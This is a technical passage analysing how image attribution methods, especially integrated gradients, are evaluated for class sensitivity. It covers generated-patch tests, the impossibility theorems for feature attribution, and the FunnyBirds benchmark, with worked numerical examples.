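The numerator is the sum, over the pixels of both patches, of the smaller of the two attributions at each pixel, which measures how much the maps overlap. The denominator is the sum of the attribution that each map gives to its own patch. The score is 1 if the two maps are identical and 0 if each map marks only its own patch.

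The single-feature test uses one patch, which raises A and should be null for B:

$$\min_a\; L_A(a) + \big(F_B(a) - F_B(\varnothing)\big)^2.$$

A good explanation should mark the patch for A but not for B. For each map, the researchers divide the average attribution inside the patch by the average outside it. This ratio is $q_A$ for A's map and $q_B$ for B's. The single-feature score is $\operatorname{corr}(q_A, q_B)$, the correlation between the two ratios across images.

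The null-feature test returns to two patches but explains only A. Patch $a$ raises A. Patch $b$ raises B and must be null for A under a stricter condition than in the double-feature test:

$$\min_b\; L_B(b) + \big(F_A(a,b) - F_A(a)\big)^2 + \big(F_A(b) - F_A(\varnothing)\big)^2.$$

The extra penalty means that patch $b$ should not affect A even when patch $a$ is absent. This matters because a null feature, by definition, has no effect in any combination with the other features. With two patches there are only two combinations to check, but with ten there would be 512, and the researchers say that adding features makes the optimization harder. They generate 1,000 images for randomly chosen classes and average a score for how much of A's attribution goes to patch $b$.

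### Results

Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Double-feature | Single-feature | Null-feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.039 | 0.759 | 0.047 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.176 | 0.050 | 0.135 |
| IBA | 0.191 | 0.295 | 0.211 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.344 | 0.759 | 0.534 |
| Gradient | 0.469 | 0.684 | 0.835 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.507 | 0.934 | 1.03 |
| FullGrad | 0.931 | 0.951 | 1.00 |

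Extremal Perturbation searches for the smallest region of the image that preserves the score. IBA replaces features inside the network with noise and keeps the smallest region that carries the information needed for the prediction. DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values with backward rules like those of DeepLIFT, and FullGrad combines gradients and biases from all layers. The other two methods were guided backpropagation, which scored 0.555, 0.979 and 0.704 in the same column order, and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, which scored 0.469, 0.845 and 0.452.

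In the double-feature test, Grad-CAM, IBA and Extremal Perturbation mark the right patch for each class. Khakzar and colleagues write that the gradient, guided backpropagation, DeepSHAP and integrated gradients "slightly switch to the other feature" when the target changes. They apply this description to scores ranging from 0.344 to 0.555, and integrated gradients has the best score of the four. They conclude that many methods produce roughly equivalent explanations for different outputs. This conclusion fits FullGrad, which scores 0.931, much better than it fits integrated gradients.

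Integrated gradients also beats the plain gradient in the double-feature and null-feature tests, so adding up gradients along a path seems to help, but the plain gradient does better in the single-feature test. The table gives one number per method and test, with no measure of spread, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller differences would appear again if the experiment were repeated.

### How far the attribution moves

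The researchers don't report what share of the attribution lands on the right patch, but the double-feature score puts a limit on it. As an illustration, suppose that each patch is a single pixel, that the map for A is $(3, 1)$ and that the map for B is $(1, 3)$. Each map gives three quarters of its attribution to its own patch. The pixel-wise minimum is $(1, 1)$, so the score is

$$\frac{1 + 1}{3 + 3} = 0.333,$$

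close to the 0.344 of integrated gradients.

More generally, suppose that the attributions are never negative, that the two maps have the same total over the patches, and that each gives a share $s$ of this total to its own patch, where $s$ is at least one half. The overlap is then $1 - s$ on each patch, so the score at the level of whole patches is

$$\frac{2(1 - s)}{2s} = \frac{1 - s}{s}.$$

Setting this equal to 0.344 gives $s = 1/1.344$, or about 74 per cent. A method that ignored the class would have a share of 50 per cent, and a perfect method would have 100 per cent.

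The figure of 74 per cent is an upper limit because the actual score compares individual pixels rather than whole patches. Suppose each map marks a random third of the pixels in both patches, all equally strongly and regardless of the class. Only about a third of the pixels marked in one map are also marked in the other, so the score is about 0.33, even though each map divides its attribution evenly between the patches. Grainy maps can therefore score well without switching at all. Maps from integrated gradients are often grainy, so the method's true share may be well below 74 per cent.

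The limit applies to a single image with a score of 0.344. If scores vary a lot between images, the average share could be somewhat higher than this limit. For example, if half the images scored 0 and the other half 0.688, the limits would be 100 and 59 per cent, which average to about 80 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the maps have no negative values, but integrated gradients produces both signs. How one handles the signs can change the score completely. For the opposite maps in the earlier softmax example, $(0.5, -0.5)$ for A and $(-0.5, 0.5)$ for B, the score is −1 with the signs kept. With absolute values, it is 1, the same as for a method that ignores the class. If negative values become zero, it is 0, a perfect score. Khakzar and colleagues describe 0 and 1 as the extremes of the score, so they presumably made the maps non-negative, but they don't state how in the paper.

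The score also depends on the overall strength of the maps. A method that gives $(1, 1)$ for A and $(10, 10)$ for B ignores the class, yet scores $2/11$, or about 0.18. In the published version, the researchers mention using the background attributions for scaling, which may prevent this, but they give no formula.

### Whether the other patch deserves some credit

Some of the attribution on the other patch could even be correct. The double-feature penalties require that removing patch $b$ leaves A unchanged when patch $a$ is present, but they allow patch $b$ to raise A when it is alone. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly each patch is present, from 0 to 1, and that A's score is

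$$F_A = \min(1,\; a + 0.5b).$$

With both patches fully present, the score is 1, and it stays at 1 if we remove patch $b$, so the penalty is zero. But patch $b$ alone raises the score to 0.5, so it is relevant to A. On the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the score rises for the first two thirds of the way and then stays at 1. Integrated gradients gives $2/3$ to patch $a$ and $1/3$ to patch $b$, which is reasonable.

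If B behaves the same way with the patches reversed, each map has a share of 67 per cent on its own patch, and the score for whole patches is 0.5. This is worse than the actual score of integrated gradients, even though both maps are correct. Khakzar and colleagues call patch $a$ the "dominantly contributing" feature for A, which allows for a smaller contribution from patch $b$. The double-feature score still measures how much two maps differ, but not how much of the remaining overlap is an error.

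### How much goes to a null patch

The null-feature test closes this gap with its extra penalty. Integrated gradients scores 0.534 on this test, compared with 0.135 for Grad-CAM and 0.047 for Extremal Perturbation, so it gives substantial attribution to a patch that hardly affects the score being explained.

It is less clear what 0.534 means as a share. The researchers define the null-feature score as the attribution on the null patch relative to the total attribution:

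$$\frac{\sum_{i \in b} S^A_i}{\sum_i S^A_i}.$$

(The printed formula has patch $a$ in the numerator, apparently by mistake.) On this definition, integrated gradients would put more than half of its attribution on the null patch. But DeepSHAP scores 1.03, and a share of a non-negative total can't exceed 1. FullGrad's score of 1.00 would also mean that it puts all of its attribution on the null patch and none on the patch that raises A. That is hard to believe, because FullGrad's maps for A and B are almost the same, so it has no way to pick out the null patch.

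The numbers make more sense if the researchers divided the attribution on the null patch by the attribution on A's own patch. FullGrad's 1.00 would then mean that it gives the two patches equal attribution, as one would expect. For integrated gradients, 0.534 would mean that the null patch gets about half as much attribution as A's own patch, so A's own patch gets $1/1.534$, or 65 per cent, of the total for the two.

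If this reading is right, the null-feature scores can be compared with the limits from the double-feature test. The table converts both into the share of attribution on the right patch. The conversion is an illustration and does not come from the paper.

| Method | Upper limit from double-feature score | Estimate from null-feature score |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 96% | 96% |
| Grad-CAM | 85% | 88% |
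| IBA | 84% | 83% |
| Integrated gradients | 74% | 65% |
| Gradient | 68% | 54% |
| DeepSHAP | 66% | 49% |
| FullGrad | 52% | 50% |

For Extremal Perturbation, Grad-CAM, IBA and FullGrad, the estimate and the limit differ by at most three percentage points. The two figures come from differently optimized images, so the estimate can slightly exceed the limit, as it does for Grad-CAM. For integrated gradients, the gradient and DeepSHAP, the estimate is 9 to 17 points below the limit. These three methods calculate a separate value for every pixel and tend to produce grainy maps, which can lower the double-feature score without changing the shares. This pattern supports the suspicion that 0.344 makes integrated gradients look better than it is. Its attribution favours the right patch, but perhaps by about two to one instead of three to one.

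### What the single-feature correlation misses

Integrated gradients scores 0.759 in the single-feature test. This score is a correlation across images, so it doesn't mean that the map for B gives the patch 76 per cent as much attribution as the map for A does.

Suppose that in three images, A's map is 10, 20 and 30 times as strong inside the patch as outside. If the ratios for B's map are 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, the correlation is exactly 1, the worst possible score, although B's map is barely stronger inside the patch. If B's ratios are 20, 10 and 20, the correlation is 0, which seems excellent, although B's map is at least ten times as strong inside the irrelevant patch as outside in every image.

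A correlation of 0.759 means that when A's map is especially strong on a patch, B's map tends to be strong there too. This could happen because B's map wrongly marks the patch as evidence for B. It could also happen if some patches contrast more with the noise and receive more attribution for every class, even if the amount for B is small. The average values of $q_A$ and $q_B$ would help distinguish these cases, but the researchers don't report them.

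Khakzar and colleagues show maps for one example image, and only Grad-CAM's map avoids the patch when explaining B. This is better evidence than the correlation that the other methods mark the wrong feature, though it covers only one image. Extremal Perturbation has the same correlation as integrated gradients, 0.759, despite its excellent results with two patches. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that methods based on removing features may settle on the only predictive patch in the image, even when it predicts another class. This can't explain the result for integrated gradients, which doesn't search for a region in this way.

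### Earlier layers and duplicate features

Grad-CAM does much better than integrated gradients in all three tests, but it works on a late layer, which makes its task easier. IBA and Grad-CAM++ can be applied to any layer, so the researchers tested both on four successive layers of a ResNet, a common type of image classifier.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA, double-feature | 0.327 | 0.337 | 0.207 | 0.191 |
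| Grad-CAM++, double-feature | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.899 | 0.469 |
| IBA, single-feature | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.158 | 0.295 |
| Grad-CAM++, single-feature | 0.979 | 0.823 | 0.761 | 0.845 |

In the double-feature test, both methods separate the classes much better at layer 4 than at layer 1. IBA scores 0.327 at layer 1, close to the 0.344 of integrated gradients on the input pixels. Some of the gap between integrated gradients and the best methods may therefore come from the choice of layer. Khakzar and colleagues recommend the deep layers, though their single-feature results support this less clearly, since both methods have their lowest correlation at layer 3.

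The last test in the paper concerns duplicate features and involves only one class. The researchers generate two patches that each raise A to the same value, and having both raises it no further. They expect a good method to divide the attribution equally between the patches, and they measure this by the correlation between the two patches' attributions across images, where higher is better. Integrated gradients scores 0.212. Guided backpropagation scores highest, at 0.703, but the researchers warn that it may mark both patches simply because it marks everything, including null patches.

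The correlation is also a poor measure of equal division. If a method always gives the patches a combined attribution of 1 and divides it almost evenly, with 0.51 and 0.49 in one image and 0.49 and 0.51 in the next, the correlation is −1. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a method divides attribution unequally. Extremal Perturbation scores −0.680, however, and its example maps do highlight only one of the two patches.

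### The baseline in the experiment

The paper doesn't give the baseline or the number of steps for integrated gradients. The researchers must have used a baseline other than the noise image, at least in the single-feature test, although the noise image would be a natural choice because they define the patches' effects relative to it. With that baseline, every background pixel would receive an attribution of zero, and the single-feature score would be undefined because it divides by the average attribution outside the patch.

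An earlier study by the same group, included in Khakzar's dissertation, used integrated gradients with 50 steps and a baseline of zero. If the researchers kept these settings, they tested the patches against noise but computed the attributions against the zero baseline. A patch that doesn't change a score when it replaces noise may still change it when it replaces the baseline.

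## Why credit can remain on a feature the output does not use

In the null-feature test, integrated gradients gave the null patch roughly half as much attribution as the patch that raised class A's score. Khakzar and colleagues count this as a failure of the method, since removing the null patch barely changes that score. But the network may respond to the patch in ways that removing it doesn't reveal, or the measurement may give a correct map a poor score.

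### Patches that matter at half strength

The researchers check that a patch is null by comparing images in which each patch is either fully present or absent. Integrated gradients evaluates the network on images in which the patches are at partial strength.

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the strengths of patches $a$ and $b$, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and suppose that A's score is

$$F = x_1 - 3x_1x_2(1 - x_2).$$

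The second term is zero when $x_2$ is 0 or 1, so the score is 1 with patch $a$ and 0 without it, whether or not patch $b$ is there. Patch $b$ therefore passes every check for a null feature. But when patch $a$ is fully present, patch $b$ at half strength lowers the score from 1 to 0.25.

On the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, both strengths equal $\alpha$, and the attributions are

$$\int_0^1 (1 - 3\alpha + 3\alpha^2)\,d\alpha = 0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad \int_0^1 (-3\alpha + 6\alpha^2)\,d\alpha = 0.5.$$

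Patch $b$ gets −0.125 on the first half of the path, where it lowers the score while patch $a$ is still weak. It gets 0.625 on the second half, where it becomes harmless again and the score rises. The effect is larger there because patch $a$ is stronger. The Shapley value gives 1 to patch $a$ and 0 to patch $b$ because it only adds whole patches.

The null patch can get more than half of the score. If we replace the 3 in the formula with a 6, integrated gradients gives patch $a$ nothing and patch $b$ all of it.

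None of this violates Sensitivity(b), which requires zero attribution only if the function does not depend on the variable at all, because this function does depend on $x_2$. Khakzar and colleagues take their definition of a null feature from game theory, where a player either joins a group or stays out. Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients corresponds instead to Aumann-Shapley cost sharing, a method from economics. In that method, the cost of a project depends on how much each participant demands, so intermediate amounts count.

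Patch $b$'s attribution of 0.5 correctly describes how A's score built up along the path, but a user cannot tell from it whether the score would fall without the patch.

Trained networks could plausibly behave like this. GoogLeNet's scores rose steeply in very dark copies of a photograph and then levelled off, so a network's response to a feature at partial strength can differ greatly from its response at full strength. Khakzar and colleagues report only the effect of removing whole patches. One could test the explanation by blending each patch with the noise at 11 strengths and running the network on all 121 combinations. If A's score never changed with the strength of patch $b$, the explanation would fail for that image. The attributions inside patch $b$ would then have to sum to zero with the noise image as the baseline.

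### Pixels that cancel inside a patch

In the single-feature test with the noise image as the baseline, only the pixels in patch $a$ differ from the baseline. By completeness, their attributions for class B sum to B's score with the patch minus B's score on pure noise, and the optimization keeps this difference close to zero. The patch can still be visible in the map, because positive and negative attributions within it can cancel. With two patches, completeness fixes only their combined total, which is why the null patch could still get half the score in the previous example.

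Suppose the patch has 2,500 pixels, each with an attribution of either 0.01 or −0.01. For A, 1,500 attributions are positive and 1,000 are negative. For B, there are 1,250 of each. The table shows the patch's total under three ways of handling the signs.

| Class | Signs kept | Negative values set to zero | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| B | 0 | 12.5 | 25 |

When the maps omit signs, the patch looks equally strong for both classes, although it raises A's score by 5 and leaves B's unchanged. The map for B is still correct, because half of the pixels count in favour of B and half count against it, and their effects cancel. The optimization's penalty depends only on the net change in B's score, so a patch can avoid it by containing either no evidence about B or equal amounts for and against.

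Keeping the signs would solve this problem but make the single-feature test too easy to pass. With the noise baseline, any complete method that gives unchanged pixels zero attribution would put a total close to zero on the patch for B, however badly it divided that total among the pixels.

The effect of cancellation on the published scores depends on whether the researchers kept the signs of the attributions, which they don't state. If they did, cancellation would lower the total on the null patch, so it couldn't explain a score of 0.534. DeepSHAP's null-feature score of 1.03 is some evidence that they did, since signed attributions could put 1.03 of the total on the null patch and −0.03 on the rest of the image. But a different denominator would also explain that score.

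Khakzar's dissertation discusses the opposite problem, in which noise makes a method look class-sensitive. In an earlier test, the plain gradient counted as class-sensitive because its maps for different classes had a low correlation. Khakzar attributes this to "a mere shift in noise" and says that the patch tests avoid the problem. They avoid it only partly, because grainy maps can still get a good double-feature score without switching patches. Fine-grained variation can make a method look more class-sensitive in one test and less so in another.

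### Null against noise but not against the baseline

Khakzar and colleagues probably used a baseline of zero for integrated gradients, because a noise baseline would make the single-feature score divide by zero, as the last section noted. In the published version, they write that they use background attributions "only for scaling". This fits the inference, since integrated gradients would have no background attributions with a noise baseline. The inference isn't certain, because a program can avoid division by zero by adding a tiny constant to the denominator.

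Khakzar and colleagues say their framework does not depend on the choice of reference image. That is true of generating the patches, which works on any background, but the attribution method should then use the same background as its baseline.

Suppose a patch is a single pixel with the value $x$, which is 0 in the baseline, 0.5 in the noise image and 1 in the finished patch, and B's score is $4\min(x, 0.5)$. Replacing the patch with noise leaves the score at 2, so the patch is null for B by the researchers' definition. But the score is 0 at the baseline, so completeness requires integrated gradients to give the patch an attribution of 2. The test would count all of it as misplaced.

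In this example, the measurement is at fault. The researchers could avoid the problem by using the noise image as the baseline and comparing the patches only with each other. The double-feature score would still work, as would a null-feature score that divides by the attribution on patch $a$, but the single-feature score would need a new denominator.

### Patches that are only nearly null

Some of the credit may be deserved because the optimization doesn't make the patches exactly null. In the tests with two patches, the published average change is 7.1 per cent of the whole score. How much attribution this justifies depends on how much of the score was already present when the input was pure noise.

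Suppose A's score is 12 with both patches, and the null patch contributes 7.1 per cent of that, or 0.85. If pure noise scores 0, patch $a$ contributes the other 11.15. A correct map would then give the null patch about 0.08 times as much credit as patch $a$, far below the 0.534 that integrated gradients gives. If pure noise scores 8, patch $a$ contributes only 3.15, and the correct ratio is 0.27. For the correct ratio to reach 0.534, pure noise would have to score about 80 per cent as much as the image with both patches. That seems unlikely, because the researchers optimized patch $a$ to activate A, but they don't report the scores on noise, so it remains possible.

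The same uncertainty affects the double-feature test. In the earlier example with the logits $A = 3x_1 + x_2 + 5x_3$ and $B = x_1 + 3x_2 + 5x_3$, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the two patches and $x_3$ the rest of the image. The correct attributions on the patches are $(3, 1)$ for A and $(1, 3)$ for B. These values gave a double-feature score of 0.333 in the last section, which is close to the result for integrated gradients. But here neither map contains any error.

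Removing $x_2$ lowers A from 9 to 8, a change of 11 per cent. If the coefficient of $x_3$ were 10 instead of 5, removing $x_2$ would lower A from 14 to 13, a change of 7.1 per cent, and the double-feature score would still be 0.333. The reported average is therefore consistent with the overlap being correct, though the rest of the image would again have to supply most of the score.

A better score does not prove that another method's map is more accurate. Extremal Perturbation keeps the marked region small, so it may leave out a patch that makes a small but real contribution. In this example, a method that marked only the larger contributor for each class would get a perfect score of 0, which is better than the correct map's score.

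*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) avoids approximate nullness with a test called DiFull, which establishes whether a feature could have influenced the output. Any credit given to a feature that could not have done so is definitely wrong. But if an input variable cannot influence the output, its gradient is zero everywhere, so integrated gradients gives it exactly zero by Sensitivity(b). Integrated gradients therefore passes automatically, and passing is little evidence of how it treats a patch that the network could use for A but does not need in a particular image.

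### Evidence from the other methods

The path and the baseline can't explain every high score in the null-feature test. The plain gradient uses neither, yet it scores 0.835, which is worse than integrated gradients. It measures the effect of tiny changes to the finished image, and these can change the output even if removing the whole patch does not.

Khakzar and colleagues suspect that backpropagation, the layer-by-layer calculation of gradients or similar signals, causes DeepSHAP's poor result, since other gradient methods also do badly. However, Grad-CAM also uses gradients and scores 0.135. Unlike those methods, it takes them only from a late layer.

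The tests on successive layers of a ResNet point the same way. Lower null-feature scores are better.

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA | 0.315 | 0.311 | 0.201 | 0.211 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.827 | 0.906 | 0.815 | 0.453 |

IBA doesn't integrate gradients from a baseline, but it also gives the null patch more credit in the early layers. A plausible reason is that these layers respond to edges and colours that many classes share, and the network separates the evidence for different classes only later. If so, part of the problem comes from explaining a deep network's output in terms of pixels, and a better path or baseline would not remove that part. Testing integrated gradients itself on successive layers would provide stronger evidence.

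### Why a passed test doesn't settle how the output responds

Even if integrated gradients had passed all of these tests, a small attribution would not show that the output ignores a feature without further assumptions about the network. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every attribution method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values.

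Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who wants to know whether the output rises, falls or stays the same when one variable moves a little from its current value. As a practical example, they cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimated survival benefit.

An example with one variable shows the problem. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and the user cares about input values between 0.9 and 1.1.

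| Function | Behaviour between 0.9 and 1.1 | Gradient at 1 | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(x/0.9,\; 1)$ | Flat | 0 | 1 |
| $x$ | Rises | 1 | 1 |
| $\min(11x/9,\; 2 - x)$ | Falls | −1 | 1 |

All three functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for each. The attribution therefore doesn't show whether a small increase in $x$ would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

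The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a function of only one variable that has both. The function follows the chosen behaviour near the input, and they bend it elsewhere until the difference between its values at the input and the baseline equals the chosen attribution. Linearity ensures that the other variables can't affect that variable's attribution, and they need it only for functions without interactions between variables.

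They state the result as a limit on tests. Suppose a user looks at the attribution and decides between two possible behaviours, such as "flat" and "rising". Let $p_0$ be the lowest probability of a correct decision over all functions with the first behaviour, and $p_1$ the lowest over all functions with the second. The theorem says that

$$p_0 + p_1 \le 1.$$

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin already achieves $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, so using the attribution is not guaranteed to be better than guessing.

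The construction also covers attributions for several outputs at once, so comparing class maps doesn't show whether the classes respond differently near the input. If the second function in the table is the logit of A and the third is that of B, the attributions are identical, yet a small increase in $x$ raises A and lowers B. Attributions can also differ when the local responses are the same. If A's logit is the first function and B's is constant at 1, the attributions are 1 and 0, although neither logit responds to small changes in $x$.

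### The assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem applies only if at least part of the baseline distribution lies outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about. A black baseline usually meets this condition, but not for a pixel that is almost black. The condition also excludes questions about what happens when one variable is reset to a single baseline value and nothing else changes. If the input differs from the baseline only in that variable, the variable's attribution is the exact answer, by completeness.

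The class of possible models must also contain the constructed functions. Large enough ReLU networks meet this condition because they can represent any piecewise linear function. The class of linear models is too limited to meet it, and most attribution methods correctly identify a linear model's behaviour.

A defender of integrated gradients can object that the theorem concerns the worst case. Training might never produce the functions in the proof, and knowledge about trained networks might make attributions informative. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't rule this out, and respond with an average-case result and experiments.

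The average-case result concerns functions of the form $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The input is 1, and the average of $x^n$ over the baselines lies between 0.5 and 1. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the attribution then has the opposite sign to the slope at the input in 25 to 50 per cent of cases. This range needs a further condition, such as a baseline distribution with a mean of zero. If the mean is zero, $n = 2$ and the mean square is 0.64, the signs differ in about 31 per cent of cases. With a single baseline at 0.8, which has the same mean square, they differ in about 2 per cent.

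Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three sets of small images. They changed one variable at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded the output. They then tested how well the attributions predicted whether increasing the variable would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. Integrated gradients (with 20 steps and two baselines) and SHAP did little better than guessing in almost all cases. On some of the tabular data, the plain gradient and other local methods did much better.

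On images, however, all the methods, including the gradient, performed close to chance, so completeness alone can't explain the poor result of integrated gradients. The task may be hard because each feature was a single pixel, which may have only a tiny effect on the output. These experiments are also a poor guide to the patch tests, which change many pixels together and by a large amount.

A more basic reply is that integrated gradients was never meant to describe the effect of small changes around the input, which the plain gradient already does. In the earlier one-variable example, where the output levels off, the gradient of 0 and the attribution of 1 are both correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change at the input and the attribution measures the change in output between the baseline and the input. The theorem therefore does not show that the attribution is wrong,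 but it limits what a user can infer from it. For example, a user cannot infer from the attribution that the output does not use a feature.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend putting such questions to the network directly. If the output never changes by more than a known multiple $L$ of the change in the input, a user can run the network on $n$ random values within a distance $\delta$ of the current one. To detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$, their procedure never raises a false alarm and succeeds with a probability of at least

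$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs give a probability of 92 per cent for one variable. Ten pixels that may vary independently require roughly 20,000 runs, and covering all the pixels of a patch would be infeasible. But a user who only wants to know whether A responds to the patch as a whole can treat the patch's strength as a single variable, and a few runs may then be enough.

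## Other measurements of class sensitivity

Tests that delete parts of a photograph can mislead because the damaged image looks unnatural. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids this problem by using computer-drawn birds and training networks on both complete and incomplete birds. Integrated gradients does much better in its test of class sensitivity than in the experiment with generated patches, largely because the two tests measure different things.

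### Birds built from parts

Every bird has a neutral body with a beak, eyes, feet, a tail and wings. The researchers designed 4 kinds of beak, 3 of eyes, 4 of feet, 9 of tails and 6 of wings. These parts can be combined into 2,592 species, and the researchers chose 50 at random. They made 50,000 images for training and 500 for testing, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. In half of the training images, they removed a random number of parts, from none to all five. An incomplete bird may fit several species, so every species that has all the visible parts counts as equally correct during training.

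The main comparison uses three standard networks. VGG16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and passes information between them through a mechanism called attention. All three correctly identify at least 98 per cent of the test birds.

To test class sensitivity, the researchers take a bird and choose two other species, A and B. The bird shares exactly two parts with A, such as the beak and wings, and two different parts with B, such as the feet and tail. A class-sensitive method should give the beak and wings more attribution in the map for A than in the map for B, and the reverse for the feet and tail. Neither species is the correct answer, so the test covers classes that the network rejects, which many other tests leave out.

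Let $S^A(a)$ be the total attribution that the map for A gives to the two parts the bird shares with A, and define $S^B(a)$, $S^A(b)$ and $S^B(b)$ in the same way. The target-sensitivity score is the average over all images of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[S^A(a) > S^B(a)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S^B(b) > S^A(b)\big],$$

where a bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Random maps get each comparison right half the time, so they score 0.5. If the map for B is just the map for A at twice the strength, with no negative values, one comparison comes out right and the other wrong, which again gives 0.5. This is an advantage over the patch experiment's double-feature score, which can improve when one of two otherwise identical maps is stronger. Two exactly identical maps score 0, because equal values satisfy neither inequality.

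Hesse and colleagues also check the network's behavior, keeping an image only if removing A's parts lowers A's score more than removing B's parts does, and the reverse holds for B. This prevents a method from losing points because the network ignores the parts a person would look at. But B's parts can still affect A's score, so the check is weaker than the condition for a null patch.

The paper's supplement lists the scores for each network. Higher is better.

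| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, signs kept | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute values | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Input × gradient | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Chefer LRP | – | – | 0.95 |

Input × gradient multiplies each pixel by the gradient at the input image, without integrating along a path. RISE covers random parts of the image and records the score. Chefer LRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers.

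To see how stable the scores are, the researchers trained each network a second time. Integrated gradients' score changed by 0.005 on VGG16, 0.002 on ResNet-50 and 0.037 on ViT-B/16. Using 2,500 test images instead of 500 changed it by at most 0.008. Its lead of about 0.2 over input × gradient is therefore reliable on all three networks. The gap of 0.04 between integrated gradients and Chefer LRP is about as large as the difference between two training runs, so it is weak evidence that Chefer LRP is better.

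A version of ResNet-50 without bias terms, the constants that a network adds within its layers, helps narrow down the causes of the remaining errors. In a ReLU network without biases, halving every input value halves every logit. The gradient is then the same along the whole path from a baseline of zero, and integrated gradients equals the input multiplied by a single gradient. The logits can't level off along the path, so levelling off can't cause this network's errors. The target-sensitivity score is 0.87, compared with 0.98 for integrated gradients on the ordinary ResNet-50. The two networks compute different functions, so the drop may have several causes.

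### Direction without amount

Integrated gradients can have a target-sensitivity score of 0.98 and still switch only "slightly" between patches, as Khakzar and colleagues found. The score depends on which map gives a part more attribution, but not on how much more.

Suppose the map for A gives 51 per cent of its attribution to A's parts and 49 per cent to B's, and the map for B does the opposite. The target-sensitivity score is a perfect 1, but the double-feature score for whole parts is $0.49/0.51$, or 0.96, which is nearly the worst possible. The target-sensitivity score falls when the difference between the two maps is inconsistent across images. If that difference is normally distributed, a score of 0.98 requires a mean difference of about two standard deviations, but the mean itself can be arbitrarily small.

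Linearity makes the test even easier for integrated gradients. If the signs are kept, the test checks only whether the contrastive map for $A - B$ is positive on A's parts and negative on B's. The earlier maps $(3, 1, 100)$ and $(1, 3, 100)$ would score 1 if the first two variables were A's and B's parts, even though the maps are almost identical.

Adding up the attributions over a part also helps, because positive and negative noise in neighbouring pixels tends to cancel. The double-feature score compares the maps pixel by pixel, without this cancellation.

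Hesse and colleagues also test the relative amounts of attribution given to a bird's parts, but only for one class. They remove the parts one at a time, record how far the logit of the correct species falls, and compare the ranking of these falls with the ranking of the attributions. The average rank correlation for integrated gradients is 0.34 on VGG16, 0.18 on ResNet-50 and 0.30 on ViT-B/16. The paper rescales these correlations to run from 0 to 1, which gives 0.67, 0.59 and 0.65. On ResNet-50, integrated gradients almost always moves attribution in the right direction when the class changes, but it ranks the parts for a single class only a little better than chance.

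This second test also has a weakness. Removing a single part may barely change the output of a network that has learned to recognise incomplete birds, even if the network relies heavily on that part when others are absent. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the model processes each part separately, which may not be true. Every method they examined did poorly on the test, and the highest correlation was 0.58, for RISE on ViT-B/16.

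### What dropping the signs costs

Replacing attributions with their absolute values worsens the target-sensitivity scores. The share of wrong comparisons rises from 8 to 16 per cent on VGG16, from 2 to 14 per cent on ResNet-50 and from 9 to 26 per cent on ViT-B/16. Hesse and colleagues suggest that negative values are particularly important for identifying regions that do not belong to the class being explained.

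This is plausible because their training procedure counts a species as wrong if the bird shows any part that the species lacks, which encourages the network to treat such a part as evidence against the species. Suppose every visible part adds 2 to the logit of each species that has it and subtracts 3 from the logit of each species that lacks it.

| Parts of the bird | Attribution for A | Attribution for B |
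|---|---|---|
| The two shared with A | 4 | −6 |
| The two shared with B | −6 | 4 |
| The fifth part | −3 | −3 |

With the signs kept, both comparisons are correct. With absolute values, A's parts get 4 in the map for A and 6 in the map for B, and B's parts show the same reversal. The score falls from 1 to 0, below that of random maps, although the underlying attributions are correct. The trained networks still score between 0.74 and 0.86 with absolute values, so this reversal can't be typical, but it could explain some of the additional errors. Others may arise because noise no longer cancels when all values are positive.

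The harm from dropping the signs also depends on which output is explained. The researchers explain logits. If they explained the logit of A minus the logit of the bird's true species, A's parts would get an attribution of 0 in this example, because both species have them, and B's parts would get −10. Signed maps would still pass the test, but absolute maps would fail both comparisons. Explaining the softmax probability of A creates a similar contrast near the finished image, where the true species has almost all of the probability. Dropping the signs may therefore harm probability maps more than the published scores for logit maps suggest.

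Absolute values do slightly raise the completeness score, which measures whether the map marks the parts that matter without marking irrelevant ones. The score rises from 0.95 to 0.97 on VGG16, from 0.86 to 0.87 on ResNet-50 and from 0.88 to 0.92 on ViT-B/16. Someone who only wants a list of relevant parts may therefore prefer absolute values, since a part that counts against a species is also relevant.

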